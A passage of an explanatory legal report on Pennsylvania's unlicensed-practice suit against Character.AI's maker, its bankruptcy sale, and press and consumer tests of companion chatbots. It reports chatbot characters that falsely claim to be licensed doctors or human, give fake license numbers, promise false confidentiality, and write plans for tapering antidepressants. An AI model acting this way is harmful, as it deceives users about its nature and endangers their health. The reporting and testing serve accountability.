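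3. **Any judgment the government wants to enforce is not a money judgment.** An order to stop the unlicensed practice of medicine does not require the company to pay the state anything.

A 1984 Pennsylvania case, *Penn Terra v. Department of Environmental Resources*, resembles this one. Penn Terra was a bankrupt coal company whose surface mines violated state environmental law. The state's environmental agency sued it in the Commonwealth Court and won a preliminary injunction requiring the company to repair the land. The bankruptcy court held that the agency had violated the stay because the repairs would use up money that could go to creditors. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind the Delaware bankruptcy court, reversed. It reasoned that an order to prevent future harm does not become a money judgment just because obeying it is expensive.

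The Board is in an easier position than the agency was, because Character Technologies could probably stop its model from claiming to hold a medical license for far less than it costs to restore a mine.

The company could not avoid the exception by arguing that the Board misread the Medical Practice Act. In *Board of Governors v. MCorp Financial* (1991), a bankrupt bank holding company argued that the exception should not protect the Federal Reserve's proceedings against it until a court had found them lawful. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument because accepting it would require bankruptcy judges to review every enforcement action against a bankrupt company. The dispute over what "holding forth" means therefore stays with the Commonwealth Court. Another federal law, 28 U.S.C. § 959(b), requires a company that keeps operating in bankruptcy to obey the laws of the states where it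 operates.

Even when the exception keeps the automatic stay from applying to a suit, a bankruptcy judge can pause the suit with a separate injunction. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, asked for one to stop the states' enforcement suits against the Sackler family, which owned the company. The states opposed the request in *The States’ Coordinated Opposition to the Debtors’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2019), but the judge granted it. Maryland later appealed an extension of the injunction, and a federal district court upheld the extension in *Memorandum Decision and Order Affirming Various Orders of the Bankruptcy Court*.

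Character Technologies would have trouble getting a similar order against the Board. Purdue's injunction protected negotiations over a settlement worth billions of dollars, and lawsuits seeking money could have ruined those negotiations. The Board is not seeking anything that creditors could claim.

There is no public sign that the company asked for such an injunction, or that anyone disputed whether the exception applies. No one has reported a notice of the bankruptcy in the Commonwealth Court either, but one could easily be on the docket, because bankrupt companies routinely file these notices in their other lawsuits and journalists rarely cover them. State judges sometimes pause a case when they receive one, even if the law would let them continue, so the Board's suit could be on hold.

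### Why Kentucky's suit is in a different position

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued the company on January 8 in Franklin Circuit Court, a state trial court. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) reports that most of the complaint is about children. The state also alleges, according to the same report, that some characters called themselves "psychologists", "therapists" and "doctors" and gave minors mental health advice. No ruling on these allegations has been reported either.

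Like Pennsylvania, Kentucky wants a permanent injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reported that the state also wants civil penalties and the company's profits from the alleged violations. The penalties could reach $2,000 for each willful violation, so 10,000 of them could cost the company $20 million, the amount Disney offered for its license.

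Under the police power exception, Kentucky can probably continue its suit and have the court set the amount of any penalty. To collect the money, it would have to file a claim in the bankruptcy and wait with the other creditors. Creditors may not be paid in full, because the winning bids total a little over $52 million, not all of it in cash, and the company has to pay the costs of the bankruptcy as well as debts of more than $50 million. A shortfall wouldn't affect the Board, because it is seeking an injunction.

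Kentucky also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and the company's bankruptcy does not automatically protect them. The Pennsylvania Department of State's lawyers named only Character Technologies as a defendant.

### What the attorneys general asked for

On October 14, two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice in the Delaware court. They wrote that any sale would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", according to Bot Mutiny. The notice was meant to warn bidders and preserve the states' right to object later. It was not a lawsuit or a formal objection.

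The notice describes the Board's suit as alleging that a character held itself out as a licensed medical doctor. It lists Kentucky's as the only suit by an attorney general so far. The states' investigations, which led to the failed talks with the company, began after a family's wrongful death suit in 2024.

One example in the notice shows how a false professional claim can do harm even when the advice is sound. Two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested a character that posed as a therapist. According to Jones, it promised that whatever the user shared "stays just between you and me". The character had no legal duty of confidentiality, as a real therapist does, and by November the company was offering its users' chats for sale.

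The states set nine conditions for a buyer. The one most relevant to the Board requires the removal of characters that pose as doctors, therapists or attorneys. Most of the others concern age checks, minors' chats and the use of personal data.

According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states also warned that a buyer could undo the company's voluntary safety changes. A court order or a binding condition of sale would be harder to undo.

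### The objections in November

The states had little success with their conditions. At a hearing on October 30, Judge Shannon indicated that he would overrule objections to the auction rules, and he approved the rules on November 4. The next day, the company published a standard contract for bidders who wanted the platform. The contract contained none of the nine conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). Under its terms, investigations by attorneys general also would not count as a "material adverse effect", a serious problem that might let a buyer back out.

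At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of an independent privacy expert, known as a consumer privacy ombudsman, according to Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The ombudsman's job is to review what a sale would mean for users' data, not whether a character may call itself a doctor.

On November 11, the states objected to Disney's license, and later that month they objected to the sale of the platform. They argued that the platform's buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or respect users' requests to delete their data. According to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, Pennsylvania was one of 41 states that, along with the District of Columbia, opposed the sale of user data.

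WISR's *AG Urges Watchdog in AI Company Bankruptcy Case* reported that the office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, had joined the call for the ombudsman. Sunday said that children's information should not be "sold to the highest bidder". His published remarks on the bankruptcy did not mention chatbots that pose as doctors. No report mentions a filing in the bankruptcy by the Board or the Department of State.

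Only part of the dispute had a reported outcome by December 7. The ombudsman and the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog had objected to the choice of opening bidder for the platform because the bidder's backer was secret, but they withdrew their objections when the company named the backer. The company later announced that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, which addresses one of the states' main complaints. But The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) described regulators as still objecting after the auction, and no ruling on the states' objections to the sale had been reported.

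### The buyer

The winning bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, is a Delaware company formed on November 13. Character Technologies chose its $10 million offer as the opening bid the next day. Smirks and Pangs tried to keep its backer secret. Judge Shannon approved the choice on condition that it name the backer, which is Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

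At the auction on December 1, the price more than tripled, to over $32 million. The News International reports that $24.7 million of this is cash. Most of the rest may be debts that the buyer would take over, since its first offer also included some debts. Disney won the license for its original bid of $20 million.

The court scheduled the hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8, and no decision had been reported by December 7. If Judge Shannon approves the sales, the company expects to complete them around December 31. Another bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, can buy the platform if Smirks and Pangs does not.

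The buyer would receive users' accounts, characters and chat histories, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. These would include "Emilie", if she still exists, and the records of what other users asked her. The Board might need those records to show how ordinary people understand a character who claims to be a doctor, and it would then have to get them from the new owner.

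### What "free and clear" means

The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". A buyer pays more for a business that comes without the seller's old debts, and the seller's creditors seek payment from the sale proceeds instead. The phrase is routine and appears, in a slightly different order, in the title of the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Order (A) Approving the Purchase Agreement*, which concerned a magnesium producer.

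The legal basis is § 363(f) of the Bankruptcy Code, which allows a sale free of any "interest in such property" if one of five conditions is met. The Third Circuit reads "interest" broadly. In *In re Trans World Airlines* (2003), it held that American Airlines, which had bought most of bankrupt TWA's assets, did not have to honor discrimination claims by TWA's workers or travel vouchers that TWA had promised flight attendants to settle a discrimination suit.

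The Board's claim is different because its right to stop unlicensed practice has no dollar value, so money cannot satisfy it. One of the five conditions in § 363(f) is that a court could make the holder of an interest accept money in its place, and the TWA court relied on being able to put a dollar value on the workers' claims and the vouchers.

The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on November 16 requires a court order before closing, finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions," according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). The order must not impose obligations that the buyer has not accepted, and the buyer does not promise to follow any privacy or safety rules afterward. The parties could still change these terms, and the higher price suggests they changed at least some of them at the auction.

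An order on those terms would prevent the Board from holding Smirks and Pangs responsible for the conversation in its petition, which took place months before any closing. The term on new obligations would also make it hard for Judge Shannon to add the states' ban on doctor characters to the sale order against the buyer's wishes.

But a sale order would not give the buyer permission to break the law later. If a character told a Pennsylvania user in February 2027 that it was a licensed psychiatrist, the Board's claim would be about the buyer's own conduct, because the buyer would be running the model. In 2016, the federal appeals court in New York held that the order approving the sale of General Motors' business in bankruptcy did not protect the new company from claims based on its own conduct. That decision does not bind a Delaware court, but a contrary rule would let a business permanently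 escape state licensing law by going through bankruptcy once.

### Could an order against the company bind the buyer?

An injunction normally binds the party the court names, its officers and employees, and anyone who knowingly helps that party disobey, but courts sometimes extend an order to a business's new owner. In *Golden State Bottling Co. v. NLRB* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a federal labor agency to enforce an order against a company that had bought a bottling business while knowing about the seller's violation. Smirks and Pangs would have difficulty denying that it knew about the Board's suit, because the attorneys general described the suit in the bankruptcy court a month before the company was formed.

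The Board would still have difficulty using this rule. The bottling business was not bought out of bankruptcy, and a free and clear order could block the argument. More importantly, as far as is publicly known, the Commonwealth Court has not issued an injunction that could pass to a buyer. The Board would have to win one before the sale closed, possibly within three weeks.

The Board could instead try to bring the buyer into this case. Pennsylvania's civil rules let a successor take a party's place, but they define a successor as someone who takes over by operation of law, election or appointment. A buyer under a contract does not clearly fit that definition, although the Board could argue that a buyer in a court-ordered sale does. The Board could also ask the court for permission to add the buyer as a second respondent and amend the petition to describe what the buyer's characters say.

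A new suit would probably be simpler, and the Board would lose little by starting again because not much seems to have happened in the present one. The Board could also fix the gaps in its first petition by attaching the full conversation, describing the disclaimers and asking for a preliminary injunction immediately. Either way, it would need a new chat, from after the sale closed, in which a character claims to be licensed.

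### Would the present case become moot?

Pennsylvania courts generally dismiss a case as moot when a ruling would no longer have practical effect. Whether this case is moot depends on who ends up running the platform.

| Outcome of the sale | Who runs the characters | Effect on the suit against Character Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Smirks and Pangs buys the platform | Smirks and Pangs | Probably moot, unless the Board brings in the buyer |
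| The sale fails and the backup bidder buys it | Immersive Holdings | The same |
| Neither sale closes and the platform stays open | Character Technologies | The suit can continue |
| Neither sale closes and the platform shuts down | Nobody | Almost certainly moot |

The Board could ask the court to decide the case anyway. Pennsylvania judges sometimes rule on a moot question if it has great public importance, or if it is likely to come up again but each case tends to end before a court can decide it. Whether a company practices medicine through a chatbot is important, and the question will surely come up again, since chatbots on five rival sites gave White false Pennsylvania license numbers in June. But a case like this can last long enough for a court to decide it. The Board could sue one of those rivals, or the new owner of Character.AI, and the judges may prefer to wait for a respondent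 that still has a business to defend.

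## Has the platform changed, and do chatbots still claim to be doctors?

As of early December 2026, Character Technologies was not known to have changed anything about its doctor characters since the Board sued. There was no report that it had removed "Emilie", stopped its model from claiming to hold medical licenses, or adopted new rules for characters that pose as health professionals. Its known safeguards are disclaimers that predate the suit.

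Chatbots on five rival sites were still claiming Pennsylvania medical licenses in June, a month after the filing. Characters on Character.AI probably still claim them too, but the evidence is indirect.

### Safeguards from before the suit

Chats on Character.AI carry a notice that begins "This is an A.I. chatbot and not a real person", according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms and policies. Futurism reported that the company revised its notice after the first lawsuit over a user's death, in October 2024. A company spokesperson told White that the site already had disclaimers before Pennsylvania sued.

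By 2025, the company had also added a stronger warning for some characters. A spokesperson quoted by Futurism said that it applied when a user put "psychologist", "therapist", "doctor" or a similar word in a character's name, and that it told people not to rely on the character for professional advice. So the company knew that users were creating such characters and chose to label them rather than ban them.

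If the warning appeared only when a character's name included a medical title, "Emilie" may not have had it, because the title was in the character's description. The company may have extended the warning to all chats by the time of the suit, since its spokesperson said in May 2026 that every chat included a warning against relying on characters for professional advice. A screenshot of the investigator's chat would show which warning he saw.

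Consumer groups had already found characters that played therapists despite the warnings. The Consumer Federation of America's *Mental Health Chatbot Complaint June 10* (2025) quoted a "Therapist" character on the site that claimed to be a licensed counselor. The federation also argued that users who create characters have very little control over what the model says. That argument would help the Board attribute the false license number to the company.

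In January, more than three months before the suit, the Consumer Federation of America published a second test in *No License Required* (2026). The testers chose five of the site's most popular generic therapist and psychiatrist characters and talked with each about mental health problems. According to the report, two eventually supported the user in coming off antidepressants and wrote personalized plans for reducing the dose. One encouraged the user to follow its advice over a doctor's.

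These replies were far more dangerous than anything the petition quotes from "Emilie". The testers also found that the characters' safeguards weakened as a conversation went on, so a short chat might not reveal the worst behavior. If the state's investigator had received a plan like that, the state would have had a stronger case that the company practiced medicine and did not just claim to be licensed.

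Most of the company's other changes before the suit concerned children and self-harm. In December 2024, it added pop-up warnings in conversations about self-harm, a banner with crisis resources, and notices about time spent on the site for users under 18, according to The Next Web's *A chatbot told a state investigator it was a licensed psychiatrist*. On October 29, 2025, it said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25, according to Nolan's (2025) *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*.

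None of these measures would stop a character from telling an adult that it was a licensed psychiatrist. The state's investigation began in 2026, so "Emilie" very probably made that claim after all the measures were in place.

### Changes since May 2026

When the suit became public, The Next Web reported that Character Technologies had not said whether it would filter out chatbots' claims to hold professional credentials. The company does not seem to have announced such a filter since. It may have changed its model's instructions without telling anyone, though, and a company that is being sued has reasons to keep quiet.

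Public pages offer little more information. ConductAtlas' *Character.AI Safety Center* (2026) records that on June 16 Character.AI removed a footer link to a page about how it trains its models. This was the only change to the safety page that ConductAtlas had logged by late June, and it was unrelated to doctors. ConductAtlas started monitoring the page on May 12, so it would have missed any edit in the first 11 days after the filing.

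The company also outlined new safety measures in 2026, according to Giella, who does not give the month. They included mental health resources for users who mention suicide, closer monitoring of conversations, and a way to block other users. Monitoring could in principle catch a chatbot's false claim to be licensed, but Giella does not suggest that this was its purpose or that the company acted because of Pennsylvania.

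When the company filed for bankruptcy in October, it told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the platform was still running and that they could "continue to access all services".

### Later trials of Character.AI

No journalist or researcher seems to have repeated the state's conversation on Character.AI and published the full results. The closest example is the WNEP headline about a bot that gave the station's staff a real doctor's license number. The staff probably chatted with the bot soon after the governor's office announced the suit, which would mean the company had not fixed the problem by then. But a headline alone is weak evidence, and this one doesn't include the date of the chat.

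Two trials from the autumn tested other behavior. In one, Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce replies described in Kentucky's suit, which alleges that characters encouraged users to starve or cut themselves in 2025. The attempt failed, possibly because the company's newer safeguards on self-harm work. But Oberoi does not say how many chats the trial involved or report asking any character about a medical license.

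In November, the legal scholar Andelka Phillips asked characters on several sites whether they were human. *The Ticker Tape* quotes two replies from Character.AI. A time-traveling character answered, "Yes, I am", and one based on Oscar Wilde answered, "I am quite human, I assure you". Characters on Nomi and Kindroid also claimed to be human, with some hedging, while the assistant Pi said it was an AI.

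Both replies from Character.AI contradict the notice on the site. Six months after the suit, its characters still gave false answers to direct questions about themselves in order to stay in their roles. A doctor character would therefore probably still claim to be licensed, unless the company had blocked that specific claim. The Wilde reply also illustrates the company's defense, since hardly anyone would be fooled by it, but a psychiatrist character's answer about a license is much easier to believe.

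### What the buyer has promised

The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, has made no known promise about characters that pose as doctors. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, Character Technologies described the buyer as "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards that Character.ai has upheld". Colin Adams, the company's chief executive, made a similar general statement.

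The attorneys general wanted a buyer to remove characters that pose as doctors, but the announcement does not commit the buyer to do so. A promise to maintain existing standards would let the buyer keep allowing doctor characters with a disclaimer, if the site allows them now.

### Spotlight PA's test of other chatbots

The best evidence about the rest of the industry comes from Spotlight PA, a nonprofit news organization. In June 2026, White reported on a test modeled on the state's conversation with "Emilie". The newsroom found 10 popular companion and role-playing chatbots through online articles and message boards. A reporter then chose a ready-made doctor character or, where necessary, wrote a description to create one.

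The reporter gave each chatbot a made-up list of symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Some replied that they didn't have enough information and asked more questions. The reporter also asked about credentials, and characters on five sites gave false Pennsylvania medical license numbers.

| Site | How the character was set up | Details White reported | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | Ready-made ("Dr. Jenna") | Suggested depression, asked about family history, claimed five years of practice | No answer about safeguards |
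| Replika | By the reporter | Declined to give advice until told that it was a doctor | Had "taken measures" after the Pennsylvania suit |
| Nomi.AI | By the reporter | Only the false number | No answer about safeguards |
| Kindroid | Not stated | Only the false number | Its terms rule out medical advice |
| Janitor | Not stated | Only the false number | No answer about safeguards |

"Dr. Jenna" is the closest match to "Emilie", because anyone on Talkie could find the character and start describing symptoms. Talkie listed more than 37,000 "connectors" for the character. White does not define the term, but if connectors are users, "Dr. Jenna" may have reached many more people than "Emilie", because the 45,500 interactions listed for "Emilie" are probably messages.

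The Replika character played a doctor only after the reporter told it to, and then said, "Let's focus on getting you feeling better, shall we?" The Board would find it harder to sue over a chat like this, because the user knows the claim came from their own instruction and the company has not offered the character to the public as a doctor.

Kindroid told White that its terms say the product is for "entertainment and creative exploration" and does not practice medicine. A company's own terms cannot settle whether it is practicing medicine under the law, but they might affect how a court thinks users understand the chats. Kindroid declined to comment on the possibility of being sued.

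Replika's statement is the only public sign that the suit led a company to change anything. Replika did not say what measures it took or when. If they were already in place during the test, they did not stop the character from giving out a number.

The state did not directly address the five sites. A Department of State spokesperson would not discuss possible investigations or lawsuits, and encouraged the public to report chatbots to the hotline. Rosie Lapowsky, a spokesperson for Shapiro, talked about the "millions of children and teens" who rely on chatbots for information and about technology "preying on our kids". Those concerns are more relevant to the Senate's bill on chatbots and minors than to a test in which a reporter asked a chatbot for a medical diagnosis.

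### How far a suit against one company reaches

White's test suggests that the suit had not deterred the rest of the industry after a month. The other companies had some reason to pay attention, since the case had received national news coverage and the state had said more suits could follow. But an injunction against Character Technologies would not bind them, so the Board would have to sue each company separately. The evidence would also differ from site to site, as it does for "Dr. Jenna" and the Replika character.

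The test has several limits. White names five of the 10 sites, gives no individual results for the others, and does not report whether Character.AI was among them. The newsroom chose the sites from articles and message boards rather than usage figures, so although half of them gave false numbers, the share among all such sites could be different. The story also does not report how many attempts the newsroom made on each site, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently the next time. The companies may also have changed their models since June.

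Even so, the five examples show that the problem is not limited to Character.AI. A commentary from The Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, describes the claims made by "Emilie" as close to a textbook case of unauthorized practice. It predicts that few future cases will look like this one, because companies' disclaimers show that they already know the risk of chatbots openly claiming to be professionals. White's test casts doubt on that prediction, since characters on all five sites claimed to be licensed even though every site had some kind of disclaimer.

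The prediction could still prove right in the longer term. ChatGPT, Claude and Google Gemini passed the same test. If the role-play sites began to pass it too, the remaining disputes would be about chatbots that give medical advice without claiming a credential, where the Board's legal theory is much weaker.

Legislation can cover a whole industry. By November, seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). Pennsylvania is not among them. A ban on AI therapy might not apply to a character that claims to be a surgeon, and a state would still have to enforce it against companies that ignored it.

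Pennsylvania's task force does not appear to have led to a second lawsuit, and no other enforcement action by it had been reported by early December. The latest public count of complaints seems to be the 18 from May. The task force may have investigations under way that the department has not disclosed. Its investigators could also check the five sites named in White's story without waiting for another complaint.
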